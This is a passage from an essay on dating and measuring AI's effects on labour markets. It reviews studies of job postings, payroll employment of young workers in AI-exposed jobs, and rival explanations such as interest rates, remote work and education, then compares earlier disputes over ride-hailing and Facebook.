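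Comparing all affected hospitals with unaffected ones gives an estimate that the reform raised capital relative to labour by about 18%, which is 1.5 times the estimate from the usual regression. Most of the response came at low doses, and beyond those a larger dose slightly reduced it, so a single slope is a poor summary. About 15% of the hospitals were unaffected. Studies of AI across occupations seldom have an unaffected group, so they have to compare occupations with different doses.

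Another problem with measured use is that firms and workers choose it, so the growth or decline that led a firm to use AI can look like an effect of AI. When dose and timing both vary, the usual regression also gives biased estimates if effects grow over time, as it does with staggered adoption.

### Job postings and layoffs in 85 occupations

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of firms choosing their own dose by giving each of 85 occupation groups its theoretical exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues. The treatment date is ChatGPT's release.

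To express the dose in more familiar units, they surveyed about 25,000 US workers, found that AI use rises by 0.338 points for each point of exposure, and restated exposure as predicted use. The coefficient for job postings goes from −0.090 to −0.090 / 0.338 = −0.266, and its statistical significance is the same. Because only the units change, the dose is still fixed over time and the study still depends on a single date.

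| Outcome | Per ten points of predicted use | 95% interval | Most exposed quarter of occupations against least exposed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | −2.7% | −8% to +3% | −4% | −11% to +2% |
| Workers moving into unemployment each month | +0.14 points | −0.10 to +0.37 | +0.20 points | −0.18 to +0.58 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant. Hartley and colleagues contrast the estimates with their survey, in which the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. They conclude that the data rule out anything close to large-scale displacement.

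That is reasonable for job postings up to early 2025, but the evidence on layoffs is weaker. About 1.1% of workers move into unemployment each month, so an extra 0.58 percentage points would raise that rate by about half.

The timing also makes the effect per point of use look too small. The postings data end in February 2025, while the survey ran from December 2024 to March 2026, so most of the measured use came after the postings. If the differences in use between occupations were on average half as large in 2023 and 2024, the true effect per point would be twice the estimate, and the interval would be twice as wide.

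The analysis does find a large effect when it uses Anthropic's exposure score, which draws on observed use. Postings fall by 11% for every ten points of predicted use, and the result is significant at the 1% level. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because people may use AI most where firms were already cutting costs. They may be right, but the score could also be a better guide to which jobs AI affects. Checking whether postings in the high-use occupations were already falling before ChatGPT's release would help distinguish these explanations.

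### Two dates on Codeforces

Yao used two AI releases in the study of Codeforces. Yao grouped users by when they entered their first rated contest relative to the preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, and used ChatGPT's release to divide the "before" and "after" periods. Using Copilot's date for both would have left the newest group with almost no "before" period, because its members started competing after that date. The drawback is that their "before" period already includes Copilot.

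The table shows how practice changed after ChatGPT's release, relative to users who started in 2015 to 2018:

| First rated contest | Problems solved at the first attempt | Attempts per solved problem | Quick retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 28 June 2021 | +1.4 points | −0.07 | +0.9 points |
| 29 June 2021 to 2024 | +5.9 points | −0.33 | −1.9 points |

The newest users changed most, and in the direction that pasting in AI answers would produce. But they were also the least experienced, and beginners improve with practice. When compared at the same stage of their careers, the two later groups were equally likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, although one of them had started before either release. The difference between the newest and oldest users was also absent on the easiest problems, where AI should help most, and was largest on fairly hard ones. Yao therefore describes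 the shift without attributing it to AI alone.

The study then tests whether users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved less on Codeforces, which rates users by their contest results. A practice style one standard deviation closer to the AI pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain. The association held for users who had never reached the finals of two major competitions that ban AI, but among finalists it was small and not significant.

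Among non-finalists, the association was also stronger for those with more access to AI during training. It was −3.8 points per unit of Yao's score for those who started by 2018, −10.7 for the middle group and −23.1 for the newest.

The association was reversed at the finals of one of these competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Among the newest users, those who had moved further towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher (p = 0.055).

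Yao proposes that qualifying rounds without AI remove people who let it do their practice and keep those who use it to learn. This fits the results, but the difference between finalists and others is only just significant (p = 0.048). Finalists were also more likely to drop out of the sample because they stopped practising. Allowing for that, the difference could be anywhere from −12 points to almost zero. Yao also did not observe AI use, so a change in practice style for some other reason could explain part of the pattern.

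### Controls that absorb the effect

Researchers often add control variables to rule out rival explanations, but a control can also remove part of the effect under study. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 5%, and 3 points of that come from firms sending work to contractors who use AI. A regression that controls for spending on contractors would show only the other 2 points. Measuring the control before the treatment date avoids this problem, because AI couldn't yet have changed it.

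Yao controls for how much each user practises in a quarter, because practice volume differs between the groups and affects all three measures. Without this control, the estimate for quick retries among the newest users changes from −1.9 points to +1.8 points. If AI changed how much people practise, the estimate with the control leaves out part of AI's effect. Yao also tried controlling for rating growth in the analysis of contest scores, which barely changed the estimate. Yao called this an "over-control" because AI use may affect ratings.

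To control for interest rates, a researcher has to multiply the rate by each occupation's sensitivity to it, because the monthly constants already absorb the rate itself. If she estimates that sensitivity from the same years as the effect of AI, she may count losses caused by AI as effects of interest rates.

An earlier round of interest rate rises can be used to estimate how rates affect exposed jobs, without any influence from AI. In the twelve-quarter example, suppose interest rates rose by 2 points when release A came out, and exposed jobs had previously lost 0.5 relative to other jobs for each point. The predicted effect of interest rates is −1, which leaves −2 of the −3 for A. But if a hiring boom had made these jobs twice as sensitive to rates as before, interest rates would account for −2 and A for −1.

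## When did employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs begin to fall?

The best-known dispute over dating the effects of AI concerns Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs that AI could partly do. It centres on interest rates and the end of a hiring boom. Both sides agree that young people's prospects in these jobs have worsened, but the evidence supports start dates of mid-2020, spring 2022, late 2022 and 2024. Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

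### Payroll records: late 2022

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to September 2025. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by more than 8%.

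Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the pattern was sharpest from late 2022 and early 2023, as generative AI tools were spreading. They added that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before then, even during the pandemic. The case that AI caused the decline depended heavily on this absence of a pre-trend. However, they noted with concern that employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had grown more slowly since about 2020.

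Their graphs set every group's employment to 1 in October 2022, so all the lines meet there. This makes the groups appear to start diverging in late 2022, whatever their earlier trends.

### Vacancies: spring 2022

In January 2026, Iscenko and Curto Millet objected that this timing was too early for AI. For software engineers and customer service workers, the Stanford study's two main examples, almost half of the fall had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet looked instead at 238 million online job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. Using the same exposure score, they found that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

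The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and Iscenko and Curto Millet think the increases explain the fall. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They argue that these industries are especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

They also explain why a general hiring slowdown would show up mainly among the youngest workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The 22-to-25 group loses its 25-year-olds, who turn 26, and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by 25%. Every older group gains as many people from the group below as it loses. A hiring slowdown would have this effect in any occupation, so it can explain a gap between exposed and less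 exposed jobs only if hiring slowed more in the exposed ones, as the postings suggest it did.

### Why headcount turns later than vacancies

Vacancies, hires and headcount should start to fall at different times even if they all respond to one event. In a tight labour market, many vacancies go unfilled. If firms post 150 jobs and can fill only 100, they can withdraw 50 advertisements before hiring falls.

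Headcount peaks even later, because it keeps growing as long as firms hire more people than leave. Suppose 100 young people leave an occupation each month, by quitting or by turning 26, and hiring peaks at 130 a month in April 2022. If hiring then falls by 5 a month, it does not drop to 100 until October, when headcount stops growing. After a vacancy peak in the spring, we would therefore expect headcount to peak in late 2022, with or without ChatGPT.

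A sudden fall in hiring also produces only a gradual fall in headcount. In the next example, 100 people join an occupation at 22 each year and all stay until they turn 26. Hiring then drops to 80 a year and stays there:

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires in the year | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Headcount at the end of the year | 400 | 380 | 360 | 340 | 320 | 320 |
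| Fall in headcount since the start | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Hires as a share of headcount at the start of the year | 25% | 20% | 21% | 22% | 24% | 25% |

The same lasting cut in hiring appears as a sudden drop in hires and a gradual, four-year decline in headcount. The hiring rate (hires divided by headcount) drops and then recovers completely as headcount shrinks, even though the number of hires never rises again. If noise hides any change smaller than 5%, a researcher will see the fall in hires at once but the fall in headcount only after a year.

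The three measures can move in opposite directions. In early 2020, postings fell more in exposed occupations than in others, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. But young people's employment rose in exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, probably because office staff could work from home while restaurants and shops closed.

### Unemployment claims and first jobs: before ChatGPT

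Frank and colleagues, also writing in January 2026, used monthly records of unemployment benefit claims to estimate the risk that a worker in each state and broad occupation group was claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The gap narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. In the most exposed occupations, the risk started rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off after it.

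This is good evidence about exposed workers in general, but weaker evidence about people starting their careers. Recent graduates often cannot claim benefits, so this measure may not change when a firm stops hiring them. Part of the rise may have been a return to normal, since it started from an unusually low point after the pandemic and the risk since ChatGPT's release has been similar to its level before the pandemic. In a few states, however, including California and Washington, the risk for computer and mathematical workers increased after the release.

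Frank and colleagues studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2013 to 2020 all followed nearly the same pattern, taking more than their share of the most AI-exposed jobs in their first four months on the job market. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of these jobs than earlier classes had, and the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release.

Job search times from the same profiles suggest a later date. Until ChatGPT's release, graduates whose first job was highly exposed to AI had found work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they took longer. Search times for well-paid first jobs also lengthened after 2022, so the change may not be specific to AI.

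### Comparisons within the same firm: 2024

The Stanford authors replied in February 2026 with a new date. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, pointed to a regression that compares young people in different jobs at the same firm. In its simplest form it is:

log E[y] = α(firm, exposure group) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

In this equation, y is the number of young workers a firm employs in one exposure group in one month. The constant α accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β accounts for anything that changes employment equally across all its jobs in that month. The term γ is the change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed ones, measured from October 2022. If a bank stops hiring in every department because interest rates have risen, β accounts for the whole fall. In a simple comparison of occupations, the same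 hiring freeze would count mostly as a loss of exposed jobs, because banks employ so many people in those jobs.

By September 2025, γ had fallen by 15 log points (about 14%) for the most exposed jobs, although the abstract of the 2025 version gives 16%. The fall became statistically significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier losses.

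This was a substantial concession, but it doesn't show that AI's effect began in 2024. A small effect in 2023 could have been too noisy to detect, as in the headcount example. The regression also uses a different sample, limited to firms with at least ten young workers in every month and, on average, about two in each exposure group. That excludes small firms. It also excludes firms with no young workers in the less exposed groups, and many software start-ups must be among them. The controls could also remove part of AI's effect if firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people for every kind of job.

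A 2024 date is easier to reconcile with AI than a 2022 one, because ChatGPT Enterprise had been on sale since August 2023.

### Three more studies, three different dates

The next three studies, from spring and early summer 2026, disagree about whether anything changed at ChatGPT's release.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's quarterly records of employers and their workers to compare industries in each state by AI exposure. Hires of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Over the next ten quarters, their employment fell by 12%, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by headcount, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because headcount was smaller.

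Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries. New jobs for young people and hires to replace leavers both dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released, which a slow drift wouldn't explain. But the same comparison gives some evidence of earlier shifts in employment, hiring and separations around the start of the pandemic. The data are quarterly, so they also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events that winter. If the release did cause an immediate fall, employers were probably acting on what they expected AI to do.

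*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, a May 2026 Liberty Street Economics post by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that vacancies in AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind others before 2022, with no clear change of course after ChatGPT's release. The gap stabilised after 2023. The economists used Lightcast postings and Anthropic's exposure score, with the third quarter of 2022 as the reference period. Their start date can be earlier than Iscenko and Curto Millet's because vacancies in exposed jobs could still have been growing in 2021, but more slowly than others.

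The New York Fed economists argue that a stable gap in vacancies doesn't fit AI gradually displacing workers. That is reasonable if we expect AI's effect on hiring to keep growing as the models improve. But a stable gap doesn't conflict with the payroll data, because headcount can keep falling for years after vacancies settle at a lower level.

They also found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel, as Iscenko and Curto Millet had. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, also used Lightcast data but found that the two diverged for software developers. From the 12 months before ChatGPT's release to the 12 months after it, vacancies requiring up to three years of experience fell by 14% to 15% relative to those requiring four or more. The monthly estimates, measured relative to October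 2022, show no clear trend before the release and are negative after it. There is no such break for mechanical engineers, whose work was less exposed to AI.

The contrast between software and other vacancies may come partly from how each study defines "junior". The New York Fed economists used Lightcast's own labels, while Westby and colleagues used the years of experience that an employer asks for. Suppose firms post 1,000 junior and 1,000 senior vacancies, and then 75 of the junior ones start asking for four years of experience instead of three, so that they now count as senior. The ratio of junior to senior vacancies falls from 1 to 925/1,075 = 0.86, although the total number of vacancies is the same. The average requirement did rise, from 5.30 to 5.64 years within a year, almost entirely within the same job titles. New graduates would be worse off whether firms posted fewer junior vacancies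 or asked for more experience, but the two changes have different effects on total employment.

Two details in Westby and colleagues' study make the November 2022 date less certain. They mention that junior software vacancies were already shrinking relative to senior ones across industries from mid-2022. Their comparison with other computing jobs is also hard to reconcile with their main result, which is that junior software vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. The comparison implies a fall of about 14% in the other computing jobs and a further 13% in software, which would make the total fall in software about 25%.

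### The August 2026 revision

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised their Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2026. They extended the payroll data to June 2026 and replaced their headline regression with the simple comparison that gives the 19% shortfall. The same comparison gave a 15% shortfall in July 2025. They see no sign of widespread job losses, because total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

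They also estimated how much young people's employment changed in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, with different controls. The table gives the change from November 2022 to June 2026 in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Control | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
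| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Only the control for education makes a large difference. It halves the main estimate, from −18% to −9%, and leaves it significant only at the 10% level.

The within-firm estimates, from which the 2024 date came, turned out to be less stable. For the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. The estimates below are in log points:

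| | August 2025 version | New data, same rules for including firms | New data, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |
| Second most exposed fifth | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

For the most exposed jobs, the estimate fell by more than half and is no longer significant under the original rules, despite nearly a year of extra data. The evidence for the 2024 date is therefore weaker than it seemed in February.

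The size of the fall is also in doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it widened by only 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a widening of 5.5 points to a narrowing of 1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, and part of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

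Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their results descriptive, not causal, and say that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is responsible.

### Was the fall a reversal of the pandemic boom?

The revision contradicts the 2025 claim that exposure had not predicted young people's employment before AI. In firms with data since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 points of that fall happened by November 2022, which returned the gap to its 2018–2019 level, and the other 17 happened later.

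From mid-2020 to November 2022, exposed jobs lost 13 points in about 29 months, or 0.45 a month. From then until June 2026, they lost 17 points in 43 months, or 0.40 a month. On average, the fall did not speed up after ChatGPT's release, though its pace may have changed within each period. By this rough measure, exposed jobs began to lose ground in mid-2020.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a simple reversal should have stopped once the gap returned to its old level in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years. This is a strong argument that reversal isn't the whole explanation, though it depends on 2018 and 2019 having been normal years.

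Reversion could push the gap below its old level if firms hired too many young people during the boom and those people, now in their late twenties, are filling jobs that would otherwise have gone to new graduates. In that case, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds should have grown faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere. Instead, it was 4.8 points lower relative to the least exposed jobs, with a standard error of 3.3, so there is little evidence for this explanation.

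### Was it interest rates?

In their main reply on interest rates, the Stanford researchers use estimates by Zens and colleagues (2020) of how employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. By these estimates, the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs, because construction and similar work is very sensitive and AI can do little of it. Controlling for this sensitivity changes the Stanford estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8.

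Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research for the opposite conclusion, since Zens and colleagues found that monetary policy affects workers in easily automated jobs more strongly. Both readings are possible, because the jobs that older technology could automate are not necessarily the ones that language models can do. The control is also weak, because its estimates come from before 2020, reflect mainly the production of goods, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. It may miss much of the effect of the 2022 rate rises on software firms and banks.

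Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap could have kept widening without any new cause after 2022. In the headcount example, a lasting 20% fall in hiring in July 2022 would produce a shortfall of 15% by July 2025 and just under 20% by June 2026, close to the actual payroll shortfalls of 15% and 19%. A lasting 21% fall at the end of November 2022 would also fit, producing shortfalls of 14% and 19%.

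However, hiring would have had to stay low while interest rates stabilised and then fell, which interest rates alone can't easily explain. Real headcounts probably adjust faster than in the example, because people quit before they turn 26. In Tucker's data, the hiring rate had largely recovered within about two years. If headcounts adjust that quickly, the further widening to mid-2026 is modest evidence that something reduced young people's hiring again after 2022.

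Tucker gives the most useful estimate of how much of the fall interest rates might explain. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to past surprises in monetary policy. Surprises up to 2023 could account for at most a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12% fall, interest rates explain at most 3 points of it, leaving at least 9 to other causes.

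The payroll data show that the fall came from reduced hiring. Separations (people leaving a firm for any reason) fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This fits Iscenko and Curto Millet's hiring freeze as well as it fits AI. But the data further support the Stanford paper because the same divergence appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree. An age effect that depends on graduates starting work at 22 would not explain those cases.

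### Was it remote work or education?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many apparent effects of AI are really effects of working from home, which makes it harder to train and supervise new staff. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyse each factor separately, a two-standard-deviation difference in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicts a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI shrinks sharply.

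The date also favours a cause other than AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* gives as its simplest evidence that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But remote work spread in 2020, so if it caused the decline, the delay also needs explaining. The hiring boom of 2021 might have hidden its effect.

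Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP data and got the opposite result. When they included both measures, AI exposure predicted a larger fall than before and remote work predicted no fall. The results may differ partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used seniority labels from online profiles.

The ADP version also depends heavily on its reference year. The table shows how the junior share of hires differs, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of AI exposure, without the control for remote work:

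| Reference year | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, as published | −0.43 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.48 | −0.76 | −1.06 |
| 2018, by subtraction | 0 | +0.43 | +0.26 | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.63 |

With 2019 as the reference, almost half of the fall in employment had happened by 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month. If 2018 is the reference instead, the total fall is 40% smaller, and nearly all of it came after 2022. The data don't show which of the two years was normal.

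The effects of education are harder to separate from those of AI. Graduates who entered the job market after 2020 had spent part of their education in disrupted classes, and employers may have found them less prepared. That would reduce hiring in jobs that require a degree, many of which are also exposed to AI. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so controlling for education leaves few similar jobs to compare. The control may also remove part of AI's effect if AI is best at the written knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.18 and −0.09 as the ends of a range.

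### Onset by outcome, data and controls

| Outcome | Data | Comparison or controls | When the fall begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, ages 22–25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | ADP payrolls since 2018 | Most exposed against least exposed jobs | Mid-2020, and below the 2018–2019 level from late 2022 |
| Vacancies (Liberty Street Economics) | Lightcast | Exposed against other occupations | Before 2022, stable after 2023 |
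| Vacancies (Iscenko and Curto Millet) | Lightcast | None | March–April 2022 |
| Risk of claiming unemployment benefit (Frank and colleagues) | State benefit records | Exposed against other occupations | Early 2022, level after ChatGPT |
| Junior share of hires (Lambert and Schindler) | Online profiles, four countries | None | Early 2022 |
| Graduates starting exposed jobs (Frank and colleagues) | LinkedIn profiles | Classes of 2021 and 2022 against earlier ones | Before late 2022 |
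| Hires, ages 22–24 (Tucker) | Census records | Exposed against other industries, young against older workers | ChatGPT's release, with some earlier shifts |
| Junior software vacancies (Westby and colleagues) | Lightcast | Junior against senior vacancies | November 2022 |
| Employment, ages 22–25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | ADP payrolls since 2021 | Exposed against other jobs | Late 2022 |
| Employment, ages 22–25 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | ADP payrolls since 2021 | Jobs within the same firm and month | Significant from 2024 |

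Lags between the outcomes explain part of the spread in dates. One slowdown could have made vacancies fall from spring 2022, headcount peak later that year and hires fall by the end of the year. The controls explain the gap between the late-2022 and 2024 dates, at least in the earlier version of the payroll data. Lags can't explain the disagreement over whether anything changed at ChatGPT's release, because the New York Fed economists and Westby and colleagues both studied vacancies, though they covered different jobs and defined "junior" differently.

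### Which conclusions depend on the date?

The date matters most for judging whether ChatGPT's release could have started the fall. If the fall began in spring 2022 or earlier, the release came too late to have started it. If hires dropped abruptly at the end of 2022, ChatGPT is a possible cause, probably through its effect on employers' expectations. If the fall within firms began in 2024, a more plausible cause is the arrival of tools that companies could build into their work.

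How much of the decline AI could explain also depends on the treatment date. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, but only about 17 since November 2022. In software and customer service, roughly half of the decline recorded by late 2025 had occurred by June 2023. If AI had no effect until 2024, it can explain at most the other half.

Other findings hold whichever date is right. In the payroll data, the relative fall in employment is much larger for 22-to-25-year-olds than for older workers, comes from reduced hiring, and grew until at least June 2026. Controlling for education roughly halves the fall. Neither these findings nor the date alone can show that AI caused it. Higher interest rates, remote work and disrupted schooling all came before every candidate AI date and could have had delayed effects.

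Most plausibly, demand for exposed workers of all ages weakened in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, and something then kept firms from hiring young people at the previous pace. AI is a serious candidate for the second cause. Payroll data may soon allow a partial test. If hiring fell once in 2022 and has been flat since, the shortfall in young workers should stop widening by about the end of 2026, when nearly everyone hired before the fall has turned 26. If it keeps widening in 2027, hiring must have fallen again, which the interest-rate rises of 2022 would not explain well.

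## Has moving the date changed conclusions about other technology harms?

Researchers have had similar disputes about earlier technologies, with more years of data than they have for AI. For ride-hailing, the conclusion changed when researchers counted trips instead of using the date a service arrived, but that doesn't show that the date was wrong. The evidence on Facebook and students depends more on which colleges researchers compare than on when each one got access. For smartphones and teenagers, new rules for recording harm may explain part of its apparent start.

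### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Services such as Uber and Lyft could make roads safer by giving drunk people another way home, but also more dangerous by adding traffic, including cars that drive empty between passengers. Most researchers have estimated the net effect from the date a service entered each city, since entry dates are public and trip counts usually aren't.

In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) got launch dates from Uber and Lyft for 2,970 US cities and towns, of which 1,199 had a service before 2017. They counted a place as treated from the quarter in which its first service launched. Fatal accidents rose by 1.9% relative to other places, or by about 3.6% when they allowed each place its own linear trend. The increase grew with time since the launch, and nearly all of it came from the largest 25% of cities.

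Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, obtained monthly trip counts from Uber for neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people. They first used Uber's entry dates, as is usual, for four sets of cities and two outcomes. None of the eight estimates was significant. The four for alcohol-related crashes were all negative, while two of the four for all fatal crashes were positive. They then replaced the entry date with an index of trips in and around each neighbourhood, where 1 is the 2019 average. With this index, all five of their main estimates for alcohol-related crashes were negative and significant.

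| Study | Measure of ride-hailing | Fatal crashes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrios and colleagues | First launch in the city | All | +1.9%, or +3.6% with city trends | Above zero |
| Anderson and Davis | Uber's entry | All | +0.6% | −1.9% to +3.2% |
| Anderson and Davis | Trips, at the 2019 level | All | −4.0% | −5.7% to −2.4% |
| Anderson and Davis | Uber's entry | Alcohol-related | −2.5% | −7.4% to +2.4% |
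| Anderson and Davis | Trips, at the 2019 level | Alcohol-related | −4.8% | −7.8% to −1.8% |

(For Anderson and Davis, the percentages are relative to the average chance of a fatal crash in a neighbourhood in one month. Their trip estimate for all crashes leaves out the neighbourhoods with the least ride-hailing and allows for different shocks in each state, so it isn't exactly comparable with the entry estimate.)

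The dates Uber entered cities explain only about 3% of the variation in trips. A study that uses these dates makes a timing error, because it treats Uber's first month in a city like its third year. It also makes an error unrelated to timing, because it treats a nightlife district like a quiet suburb.

The entry estimates also had little chance of detecting the effect that the trip data imply. Ridership averaged 0.12 of its 2019 level across all neighbourhoods and months, including months before Uber arrived. If Uber was present in half of those months, ridership after entry averaged about 0.24 of that level. At the 2019 level, ride-hailing lowered the monthly chance of an alcohol-related fatal crash by 0.038 percentage points, so entry should have lowered it by about 0.038 × 0.24 = 0.009 points. The standard error of the entry estimate is 0.020, more than twice as large. Studies that date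 AI from ChatGPT's release have the same weakness for 2023, when few firms used it.

Trip counts have their own problem, because an area that attracts young professionals might get more Uber trips and fewer drunk drivers even if Uber doesn't reduce drunk driving. Anderson and Davis therefore checked daytime crashes, which seldom involve alcohol, and found almost no change where ridership grew. As a placebo test, they also shifted each neighbourhood's ridership back by seven or twelve years, to before Uber launched its app. None of the four estimates for alcohol-related crashes was statistically significant.

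The same test was slightly less reassuring for all fatal crashes. One of its four estimates was positive and just statistically significant before adjustment for the number of tests, which means that crashes had become more common between 2005 and 2009 in areas where ridership later grew most. If that rise was temporary, part of the later fall could be a return to the usual level, but if it would have continued without ride-hailing, the estimated benefit of ride-hailing is too small.

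Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) quotes the abstract of a later version of Anderson and Davis's paper, in which they estimate that traffic deaths fell by 5.4% in areas where Uber operates.

#### Does measuring use settle the dispute?

Barrios and colleagues found an increase in fatal accidents when they used entry dates, and also when they measured use by the number of Google searches for Uber and Lyft. This suggests that the increase doesn't depend only on the choice of entry dates. Searches are a cruder measure than trips, though, and the search data cover whole media markets, so they can't show which neighbourhoods used the services most.

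The two studies also handle earlier trends differently. Allowing each city its own trend nearly doubles Barrios and colleagues' estimate for all accidents and changes their estimate for alcohol-related accidents from a decrease to a small increase. Anderson and Davis control for shocks in each state but don't give each neighbourhood or city its own trend. Adding city trends to the analysis of the trip data would show how much of the disagreement comes from this choice.

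Morrison, Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *Ride-Hailing and Road Traffic Crashes*, review the conflicting results. They explain that recording only whether a service is present pulls estimates towards zero if the resulting errors are unrelated to crashes, and can bias them in either direction if they are related. But they don't think trip counts are always better. Presence may be the right measure when someone leaves the car at home because a ride will be available. They also expect real differences between places. For example, ride-hailing should prevent less drunk driving where people already take the train home.

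*VancUber* (Cairncross, Hall and Palsson, 2024) moved the date. Uber planned to launch in Vancouver in November 2012, but a regulator insisted on a minimum fare of $75, and ride-hailing stayed out of the city until January 2020. Vancouver can therefore serve as the untreated city, but its treatment date has to be the year Uber would otherwise have arrived. *VancUber* used 2013 and built a comparison from cities that got ride-hailing that year. As a check, it also used 2014, when Uber's main service reached Toronto and Montreal.

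With the later date, the estimated effect on public transport ridership changed from positive to negative, while the estimate for road deaths stayed positive. None of these estimates was significant. Moving the year also replaced every comparison city, so timing alone may not explain the change of sign. The 95% interval for deaths with the 2013 date runs from −31% to +199%, which is too wide to be useful.

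Their review of 12 other papers on road deaths found estimates from −25.3% to +3.3%. The average was −5.4% and not significant. This evidence shows that the measure of use can change the conclusion about road deaths, but not that a different entry date would.

Cairncross and colleagues also point out that ride-hailing spread to all but four of the 50 biggest metropolitan areas in the US and Canada in less than two years. Anyone who uses untreated cities to estimate its effect in 2015 therefore has to compare New York and Los Angeles with places like Buffalo and Iowa City. Studies of AI face a similar problem.

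### Facebook and student mental health

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another, until the general public could join in September 2006. During the rollout, students needed an email address from a college that had access. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses the differences in timing to estimate Facebook's effect on mental health. Its outcome data are more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of college students, collected between 2000 and 2008.

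Access dates are a much better guide to usage for Facebook than for Uber or ChatGPT. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, and by early 2006 nearly three-quarters of users logged in at least once a day.

#### How they dated access

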